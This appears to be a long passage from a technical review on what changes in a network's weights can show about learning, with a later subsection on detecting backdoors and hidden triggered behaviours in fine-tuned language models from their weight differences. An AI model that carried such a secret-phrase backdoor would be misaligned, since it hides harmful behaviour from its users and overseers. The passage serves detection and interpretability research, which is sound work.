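Ansell and colleagues also had a problem with ranking weights by change. At first, the vast majority of the most-changed weights were in the embedding matrix, which was used both to read tokens and to predict them. They suspected this was because the matrix is close to the model's output. Training these weights damaged performance on the later tasks, so they separated the two uses and froze the output copy. The ranking was therefore useful only after they had excluded weights that changed a lot for reasons other than their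 value to the later tasks. Eichin and colleagues had a similar problem when they ranked weights by loss credit.

### Starting values and zero

Whether to reset the unchosen weights to their starting values or to zero depends on how the researcher chose the weights. On MNIST, Golub and colleagues could cut the number of trained weights 60-fold if the rest kept their starting values, though this more than doubled the error rate. They could only halve the number if the rest were set to zero. They describe the random starting values as scaffolding that training builds on.

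Zhou and colleagues usually found the opposite. They studied the lottery-ticket procedure, which Frankle and Carbin introduced to find small networks that train well. The procedure trains a network, permanently sets the weights with the smallest final values to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains them again. When Zhou and colleagues froze the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the networks did significantly worse, except when they had removed a very large share of the weights.

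The two results are consistent because in both cases the better value was the one closer to the value training would have given the weight. DropBack leaves out weights that would barely have moved. If such a weight would have gone from 0.30 to 0.31, its starting value is off by 0.01 and zero is off by 0.31. The lottery-ticket procedure removes weights that end up small. If one of these went from 0.05 to 0.01, its starting value is off by 0.04 and zero is off by 0.01.

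Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing each removed weight at zero if it had moved towards zero during training, and at its starting value otherwise. This did about as well as the original procedure when they removed few weights and better when they removed many. Zeroing weights can therefore have some of the same effect as training, so good performance after zeroing does not show that the remaining weights contain everything the network learned.

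They also compared nine rules for choosing which weights to keep, using a small fully connected network on MNIST and three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The best two rules kept the weights with the largest final size and those whose size had grown most, |w(T)| − |w(0)|. Keeping the weights with the largest net change, regardless of sign, could also match or exceed the full network's accuracy, but it did less well than those two. One likely reason is that this rule zeroes weights that barely moved, including some that were large throughout training.

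Some rules for choosing weights have a natural opposite, such as keeping the largest final weights or keeping the smallest. In each such pair, when one rule did better than a random choice, the other did worse. This is good evidence that the choice of weights mattered in these networks, though all four were small and trained on easy datasets.

### Why random sets are a necessary comparison

In *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018) trained image classifiers by updating only the first tenth of the filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) in each convolutional layer and freezing the rest at their random starting values. The order of the filters means nothing before training, so choosing the first tenth is equivalent to choosing a tenth at random.

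On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet with only 10% of its filters trained reached 94.12% accuracy, compared with about 96.2% when the whole network was trained. With the other filters set to zero instead of their starting values, accuracy was 91.53%. These filters had not been moving toward zero, and even an untrained filter responds to something in the image that later layers can use.

Without the full comparison, a researcher could easily have retrained the tenth of the filters that changed most, got 94% and concluded that those filters held the skill. Comparing this experiment with DropBack suggests that choosing the weights well does help. On the same type of wide ResNet, DropBack reached 95.80% with 5 million of 36 million weights, while Rosenfeld and Tsotsos needed 14.6 million arbitrarily chosen weights to reach 95.75%. The two experiments used different training procedures, so the threefold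 difference is only a rough guide to how much selection adds.

Training only arbitrarily chosen filters works much less well on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures, training 10% of the filters gave 21.75% accuracy, compared with 35.54% when all of them were trained. A test on an easy task may therefore fail to distinguish a good set of weights from a random one.

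DARE, a method from Yu and colleagues (2023), uses an idea similar to the first experiment's. It takes the weight difference from fine-tuning, discards a random fraction p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the remaining changes become ten times larger. Yu and colleagues discarded most of the changes this way and kept the fine-tuned performance.

A single neuron shows why this can work. Suppose it has n inputs, all equal to 1, and fine-tuning raises each incoming weight by 1/n, so its weighted sum rises by 1. If each change is independently dropped with 90% probability and the remaining changes are multiplied by ten, the sum still rises by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √(9/n). That is 0.3 for 100 inputs, but less than 0.05 for 4,000. In a wide network, a random tenth of the changes, scaled up tenfold, can therefore have nearly the same effect as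 all of them when many small changes push the output in the same direction.

Suppose a researcher keeps only the changes in the most-changed 10% of weights, and the model performs as well as it did with all the changes. Those changes are sufficient, but they are not special if a random 10% would also be enough after rescaling. The skill could be spread across all the weight changes, so redundantly that almost any large sample of them contains it.

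The argument is weaker for very small sets. If only 0.01% of the changes are kept and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the noise for a neuron with 768 inputs would have a standard deviation of about 3.6, more than three times the rise of 1. A random sample of that size could not plausibly replace the grafts that Panigrahi and colleagues found.

Random controls matter for the second experiment too, because undoing a large change may do no harm. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset single layers of trained networks to their starting values and found that for many layers this made little difference. Such a layer may have changed a lot during training, but the trained network works about as well without that change. Because they reset only one layer at a time, their result does not show that the network could do without all of these changes at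 once. Two layers may each make up for the loss of the other's change, like u and v in the example where either change is enough.

### A worked case: two medical models

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines how two general language models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became the medical models MedGemma-4B-IT and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, MedGemma scored 8.5 percentage points higher than Gemma, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 4.5 points higher than Qwen2.5.

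The paper first measures where the weights changed. In the text-processing part of MedGemma, the attention matrices contain 16.7% of the weights but account for 35.0% of the squared movement. The feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, contain the other 83.3% and account for 65.0% of it. Attention weights therefore have about 2.7 times the average squared movement of feed-forward weights, so a ranking by distance per weight would put attention first.

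The next step checks whether changes to the matrices under study account for the gain. This had to come before any search for a smaller set because the paper leaves out embeddings and normalisation weights. Adding all of the matrices' changes to the general model recovered 97.4% of the gain for MedGemma and 118% for HuatuoGPT, slightly more than the released HuatuoGPT model achieved.

Attention had the larger distance per weight, but keeping only the feed-forward changes preserved more of the gain than keeping only the attention changes. In MedGemma, the feed-forward changes alone kept 69.9% of the gain and the attention changes alone kept 35.9%. In HuatuoGPT, the figures were 102.4% and 34.1%.

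The feed-forward layers contain most of the weights, so this may not mean that medical knowledge is in them. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* therefore compares these layers with ten random sets of matrices for each type of control.

| Changes kept | MedGemma, share of gain | HuatuoGPT, share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward matrices | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, same number of weights | 0.814 | 1.115 |
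| Random, same squared movement | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |

In HuatuoGPT, random sets with either the same number of weights or the same movement did slightly better than the feed-forward matrices. In MedGemma, the feed-forward matrices did worse than random sets with the same number of weights but better than those with the same movement. The paper concludes that neither family uniquely explains the gain.

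That conclusion is reasonable, but the random controls overlap heavily with the feed-forward weights they are compared with. Attention holds only 16.7% of the weights, so a random set containing 83.3% of all weights must include at least four-fifths of the feed-forward weights. The difference between 0.814 and 0.699 is also only about 18 questions out of 1,810. Smaller sets, such as a tenth of the weights from each family, would make a better test.

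Scaling down the whole update is a control that avoids this problem. Multiplying every change in MedGemma by 0.8 leaves 64% of the squared movement, almost the same as the feed-forward share of 65%. The scaled update kept 94.1% of the gain, compared with 69.9% for the feed-forward changes alone. Even at half size, with a quarter of the squared movement, the whole update kept 86.3%. The same amount of movement kept more of the gain when it was spread over both families, which is evidence that the skill does not sit mainly in one of them.

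The paper also starts from the full update and undoes one family at a time. For MedGemma, the two families make up the whole update, so undoing the attention changes leaves the same model as keeping only the feed-forward changes, and the score is again 0.699. The two tests should also agree for HuatuoGPT if all other weights were the same, but the reported scores are 0.756 and 1.024. This gap of about 22 questions is larger than the differences between the feed-forward matrices and their controls for weights and movement.

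The HuatuoGPT results are more informative when broken down by matrix type, of which each layer has seven. Keeping only the changes to one type preserved at most 51.2% of the gain, but undoing the changes to one type still left at least 108.5% of it. No single type was sufficient or necessary, so none of the seven would have seemed to matter from the undoing experiment alone.

### A minimum set of controls

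Before claiming that a chosen set of weights carries what the network learned, a researcher needs at least these comparisons:

1. The scores of the starting network and the fully trained network, so that the result can be a share of the gain.
2. Random sets with the same number of weights in each matrix. Matching only the total is not enough. In one small MNIST network, DropBack put 254 of its 1,500 trained weights in the last layer, where a random draw from the whole network would have put about 17.
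3. Random sets with the same total squared movement in each matrix.
4. The whole update, scaled down to the same total squared movement.
5. Both keeping and undoing the chosen changes, with the same random sets in each case.

Matching for movement matters because, even if all movement is Gaussian noise, the 1% of weights that move most account for 8.5% of the squared movement, while a random 1% accounts for only 1%. To match them, the researcher can enlarge the random set to 8.5% of the weights, or keep it at 1% and multiply its changes by about 2.9. The enlarged set contains more weights than the chosen set, while multiplying the changes gives the weights values they never had in training. If the chosen weights do clearly better than both versions, the amount of movement is unlikely to be the reason.

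The random sets should also have the same layout as the chosen one. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos found that training some whole filters worked better than training the same fraction of every filter's inputs. So if the most-changed weights form complete rows, the random sets should be complete rows too. Ten or more random sets are better than one, because their spread shows how large a difference chance alone could produce.

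In the third experiment, retraining, the researcher must train the random sets for as many steps as the chosen weights and tune the learning rate just as carefully. In networks with batch normalisation, the researcher should also recalculate the stored averages after changing any weights, or a working network may fail because its signals are on the wrong scale. If an optimiser chose the weights, the researcher must also run the same search on a shuffled weight difference as a control, and compute the final scores on examples that the search never used.

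## What changed weights can and cannot show about mechanism

Even when a controlled experiment shows that changes in a few weights are responsible for a skill, it doesn't show how the network performs that skill. Each weight multiplies an activation, a number from an earlier part of the network, so the effect of changing the weight depends on that number.

### Why a location is not an explanation

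Suppose that a weight matrix W receives a list of activations a and outputs Wa. Training changes the matrix by ΔW, and changes in earlier layers alter the activations by Δa. The output then changes by

ΔW · a + W · Δa + ΔW · Δa

The middle term contains only the old weights of this matrix, and it can be the largest of the three. If a weight stays at 5 while its input rises from 0.1 to 0.9 because of a change earlier in the network, its contribution rises from 0.5 to 4.5. A ranking by distance moved would leave this weight out. Fine-tuning may often work this way, with a small weight change directing certain inputs to computations the pretrained model could already perform. The weights that perform those computations barely move, so the weight difference mainly shows the change that redirects the inputs.

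A large weight change can also have no effect on most inputs. Suppose ΔW consists of a single direction, σ · uvᵀ. This change alters the layer's output only when the incoming activations have a component along v. If they have one only after a secret phrase, the model behaves normally on all other text. A researcher with the weight difference can calculate v but can't read the phrase from it.

A single weight can also take part in several computations. If a neuron responds both to sports reports and to descriptions of battles, raising one of its outgoing weights changes the model's predictions for both, even if only the sports reports caused the increase.

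### Grokking as a test case

Grokking lets researchers compare a record of changed weights with what they know about the mechanism. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained small networks on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is always the product of the same three positions in the list. The network has to learn which three from 1,000 training examples. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons soon fitted all the examples but did no better than chance on new inputs. Much later, its accuracy on new inputs jumped to 100%.

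To find the neurons responsible, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons from the trained network, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. Six neurons remained in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. The incoming weights of these neurons were about as large as those of the other neurons until shortly before the jump, then grew quickly while most of the others shrank towards zero. The small group began to reproduce the full network's predictions at the time of the jump, and the other neurons became worse at doing so.

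Some of this is the same selection effect as in plots of the most-changed weights, and the group's final agreement with the full network is largely guaranteed. The timing is more informative, because these weights grew late and fast, whereas selection alone would have produced a gradual rise from the start.

A weight record would therefore have identified the right neurons, and probably the three relevant inputs, since those neurons need large weights from them, but it would not have explained how six or eight neurons compute a product. Merrill and colleagues speculate that the neurons detect particular combinations of the three numbers. They base this on the number of neurons. Eight are enough, because there are eight combinations, and they also constructed a version that needs only six. A reviewer pointed out another design that needs only four and uses just the sum of the three numbers.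 The trained networks had more than four neurons, but this is weak evidence against that design, because training need not find its smallest version.

Researchers know much more about the mechanism for modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

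The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This gives the angle of the sum. The output layer scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. With one frequency the margin would be tiny, because some wrong answer always has a cosine of 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

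Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights and activations and by intervening on them. A combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, approximates the matrix from the neurons to the output scores with an error of less than 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with their formulas' values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss greatly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

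### What the weight record would have shown

A ranking of the most-changed weights would have revealed almost none of this. Weight decay alone would have shrunk a starting weight by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 steps, so an unused weight that started large could outrank a useful one. Each wave also spans all 113 numbers, so learning it changes the embedding weights of every number. Most neurons took part in the computation, unlike in the parity networks, where a handful took over. The modular addition network uses only a few frequencies, but a list of weights or neurons doesn't show that.

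Singular value decomposition would do better, because about ten directions dominate the matrix leading to the output scores. But when several directions have equal singular values, the decomposition can return any mixture of them, so it may blend frequencies. To separate the frequencies, a researcher has to put the possible answers in numerical order and apply a Fourier transform, which requires guessing how the network represents numbers.

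The total size of the weights would also have been a misleading guide to when the general solution formed. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could remove them from the output scores at each checkpoint and recalculate the loss on the training examples. This loss rises as the network comes to rely on the general solution. It rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during that time, then sharply between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Someone looking for the sharpest change in the weights would have found this removal and might have mistaken it for the start of the general solution.

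An informal experiment showed a similar problem with the size of weight updates. It compared small language models with one, two and three layers around the time the deeper ones learned induction, the skill that Honarvar studied. Induction appears abruptly, but this isn't strictly grokking because the model need not have fitted its training data first. The heads that learned induction were among those whose weights changed most, and the size of the updates shifted noticeably at about that time. But the updates also shifted in the one-layer model, which lacks the second layer that induction normally requires. Uneven gaps between checkpoints and changes in the learning rate make the comparison less reliable.

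Even a well-established mechanism may not carry over to another run. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that simple networks without attention learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56 for addition modulo 113), while transformers learned far fewer. Different training settings also produced different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain how waves with such frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. It attributes this to a "lottery ticket mechanism", which it also uses to explain the delay in generalisation.

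### Detecting hidden behaviour from a weight difference

Knowing what behaviour an update added is enough for some purposes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on. They apply singular value decomposition to the weight differences between a fine-tuned language model and its base model, using two matrices in each layer, and keep the 20 strongest output directions for each matrix. While the model runs, a program calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and stores the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

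False alarms become rarer as the program sees more ordinary text. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the nth one sets a new high or low along a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often falls outside the range in several directions.

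The program flagged 93% to 100% of the uses of a backdoor in nine set-ups, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In three models that developers had trained to suppress knowledge of certain topics, it detected 36% to 95% of questions about those topics. It works without examples of the hidden behaviour, which is a considerable advantage when the fine-tuning data is unpublished.

The strongest directions were not always the most useful. In one model with a backdoor, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger phrase from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan pushed the model back towards normal behaviour by removing the flagged components from its activations. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how the trigger phrase produces those activations, or how later layers turn them into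 a harmful answer.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three widely used chat models, where the directions suggested training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check these guesses against the published training data for one of the models, OLMo. Such checks matter because it's easy to find a plausible theme in a list of texts.

### Naming directions in CLIP

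In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) tried to name the directions themselves. They studied CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, so a picture of an apple lies close to the word "apple". For each attention head, they multiplied together the two matrices that determine what the head reads from one part of the image and writes elsewhere, which avoids the rescaling problem. They decomposed this product into singular vectors and described each vector as a combination of a few phrases.

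The algorithm labelled one vector "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases, and another with various shades of red. It favours phrases that are related to one another, so the labels are coherent partly by design. Gentile and colleagues found better evidence that the vectors matter by strengthening or weakening selected ones, which could reduce the model's reliance on misleading features and improve its performance on some tasks without retraining.

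When Gentile and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the directions had changed little. Fine-tuning mainly altered how strongly the model used each one, with small shifts towards the subject of the new task. If this holds for other models, a weight difference is best read as a set of adjustments to existing features. However, the naming method depends on CLIP's shared space for images and text, and they evaluated it on only the last four layers of the image model.

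### Training a model to describe its own update

Other researchers have tried to get a language model to describe the update. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a method they called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first created thousands of fine-tuned models with known differences. Each model brought up a favourite topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a particular code. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weights, so that a fine-tuned model with the adapter attached would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

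The adapter was trained on 4,660 models and tested on 100 others. Another language model scored the answers out of 5. The table compares the adapter with asking the model directly and with guessing the topic from its answers to 20 questions.

| Hidden trigger | Asking directly | 20 questions | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start of the message | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
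| Invisible character at a random position | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

The adapter's training had not included the invisible characters, so it hadn't simply learned to recognise the codes. It also worked on some models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. A second adapter could summarise the news stories that a model had trained on. But an adapter trained for one of these two tasks was almost useless for the other, which suggests that each had learned to extract one kind of information rather than to interpret weight differences in general.

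In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, to describe weight updates that contained either a new fact or a new behaviour, with no clue about the content in the prompt. The model generated 100 descriptions of each new update. At least one was correct for only 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours, and even in those cases a user wouldn't know which description to believe.

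The updates still contain some signal. The correct description was more probable with the matching update than with another of the same kind, by 0.1255 nats per token. That makes each token only about 13% more probable on average, which helps explain why the model rarely produced the correct description.

Chen and colleagues also report that earlier systems readily produce made-up descriptions of updates that contain no information. To discourage this, they used an empty or random update in a quarter of their training examples and set the correct answer to be that the model had learned nothing specific. Because a made-up answer can be as fluent as a correct one, any system that describes updates in words needs to be tested on empty or random updates.

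The model was more useful for choosing which weights to change. Chen and colleagues calculated which rows of the original model's matrices to remove so that a description such as "refuses harmful requests" would fit better. Removing 0.5% of the rows raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1%, and choosing rows for the opposite behaviour lowered it to 55.4%. This kind of control can be useful without a correct, or even readable, account of the mechanism.

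### A concentrated change in a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) looked for the source of an improvement in a chess-playing version of Qwen3-14B. The model reasons partly in latent thoughts, which are internal activations it feeds back into itself instead of writing words. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and eliminated false claims of checkmate, though the moves didn't become noticeably stronger.

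The feed-forward matrices hold about 81% of the weights in Qwen3-14B's attention and feed-forward layers and accounted for 86.2% of the squared weight change, so the change was only slightly concentrated in them. It was more concentrated in the gate projections, one type of feed-forward matrix, which hold about 27% of those weights but accounted for 56.5% of the change. The changes were also close to low rank, with an average effective rank of 2.5 out of a possible 32. In the matrix that changed most, a single direction accounted for 89% of the squared change.

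Kshirsagar then altered the latent thoughts. Replacing them with noise or with one fixed vector made no detectable difference to the share of legal moves, and removing them did only mild damage. Setting them to zero cut the share to 1% in the model before reinforcement learning and 9% in the model after it. Kshirsagar concludes that the model doesn't rely on the content of its thoughts and that the improvement is mostly in the weights.

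The experiments support the first part of that conclusion well. They give weaker evidence about which weights matter, because all six interventions altered the thoughts and none undid the changes in the gate projections. To test whether those weights matter, Kshirsagar could keep or undo their changes, then do the same for random sets of equally many weights that moved by a similar amount. Even a clear result would not show how the model determines whether a move is legal.

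### Tracing movement back to the training data

A training record can also link weights to the text that moved them. With plain SGD and a minibatch of n examples, one step changes a weight by

−(η/n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where each g is the gradient for one example. The change is an exact sum of one contribution per example, so a program can save the contributions separately and later list the passages that moved a given weight most. Adam makes this harder, because each step also depends on gradients from earlier minibatches.

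In an early informal experiment, researchers tried this with small three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia articles. Recording only the total change for each minibatch of 20 passages was too noisy to be useful, so they saved each passage's contribution separately. This took 882 gigabytes, although the model had fewer than a million weights outside its embeddings. They kept the largest weight changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that produced them.

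The weights of one neuron in the last layer changed sharply on passages containing the word "war". To test the neuron's role, the researchers set its weights to zero. This switched the prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the weights were zeroed. The neuron had not stood out from its activations alone, so the training record did add information.

But the record was misleading about what the neuron did. In the printed examples, the model predicted "war" only after the researchers zeroed the neuron, which suggests that the neuron had been suppressing the word. Zeroing it also changed over half of the predictions involving "film", "brigade", "song" and "road", and all seven involving "kakapo", a flightless parrot. Zeroing another neuron, in an earlier layer, affected predictions of 330 words, and the record had picked out only eight of them. So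 the training data can suggest what to test, but the words that moved a neuron's weights don't necessarily show what the neuron does.

### Does knowing the location help to change the behaviour?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that researchers who know where a model stores a fact also know where to edit it. The tests used GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight language model from 2021, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly.

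Hase and colleagues located each fact with causal tracing, which gives the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and adds noise to the embedding of "Paris", making the model much less likely to give the correct answer. It then restores the activations in a few layers to their values from the undisturbed run. If the probability of the correct answer recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to a single matrix, to replace the fact with a false one. They repeated the edit at nine layers.

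Edits did not generally work better in the layers where causal tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

One weakness is that ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so the location had little variation to explain. But they found much the same with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these broader comparisons, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

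They attribute this to information building up gradually across layers, so that an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing identifies where activations carry information, but the best place to intervene may be somewhere else, so they don't conclude that the method is wrong.

The objection also applies to changed weights. If fine-tuning changed layer 20 most, a new edit may still work better in layer 10, and a successful edit in layer 20 doesn't confirm that the original skill was there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) makes this second point with an experiment on truthfulness. It sampled 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each separately. Five of these single-head interventions worked as well as intervening on 16 heads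 together, although none of the five heads carried much readable information about truthfulness. As with learned grafts, a search over interventions can create an effect even where the original skill is absent.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localisation makes edits and unlearning more robust when researchers choose components by their role in a mechanism. In a test on 16 facts in Gemma-7B, editing without localisation failed at some learning rates, either because the new answers didn't take hold or because the edit damaged other facts. The mechanism-based version reliably installed the new answers at every rate tested. At the highest rate, though, its accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same was only 69.8%, compared with 98.0% at the rate that preserved them best. The paper's argument is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because causal tracing is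 only one way to choose a location, and a method that identifies how components work together may do better.

The dispute is hard to settle without knowing where the knowledge really is. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. It therefore offers a testbed in which researchers insert knowledge into chosen weights, so they know the right answer in advance. Researchers could also test a ranking of most-changed weights there. Success would be only partial evidence about ordinary models, though, because normal training may spread knowledge more widely than such an insertion does.

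### From a location to a mechanism

To explain the mechanism behind a change in weights, and not just its location, a researcher must describe the computation well enough to predict which inputs the network will get wrong after a particular intervention. Predicting a general drop in accuracy isn't enough, because many different mechanisms would lead to one.

For example, suppose a parity network has eight remaining neurons, and each detects one combination of the three relevant numbers. The researcher can record the activations for all eight combinations while varying the other 37 numbers at random. Each neuron should then respond to only one combination. Removing a neuron should disrupt the network's answers only for that neuron's combination, which makes up an eighth of all inputs.

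Testing individual neurons can distinguish the alternative designs. In Merrill and colleagues' six-neuron design, removing any one of four neurons disrupts one combination, while removing either of the other two disrupts two. In the four-neuron design, the activations depend only on the sum of the three numbers, so every neuron should respond in the same way to (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). These tests can be run without the weight history, although the history helps to find the neurons worth testing.

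In a fine-tuned model, an explanation of the mechanism also has to include weights that didn't change. To study a backdoor, a researcher could start with a changed direction and find which words produce activations along it. They could then copy that component of the activations from a prompt with the secret phrase into an otherwise identical prompt without it. If the direction is part of the mechanism, the harmful behaviour should appear without the phrase, and removing the component from the prompt with the phrase should stop it. The same interventions using random directions of equal strength should have neither effect. Repeating the copying experiment in later layers would show how the largely unchanged parts of the model turn the signal into an answer.

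These tests take much more work than ranking weights. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took considerable manual effort, even for a one-layer network and a single arithmetic task, and that their measures of progress apply only to that task. They also could not predict when the jump in accuracy would happen. In a large language model, a researcher would probably have to start with one narrow behaviour, and other parts of the model may produce the same behaviour in a different way.
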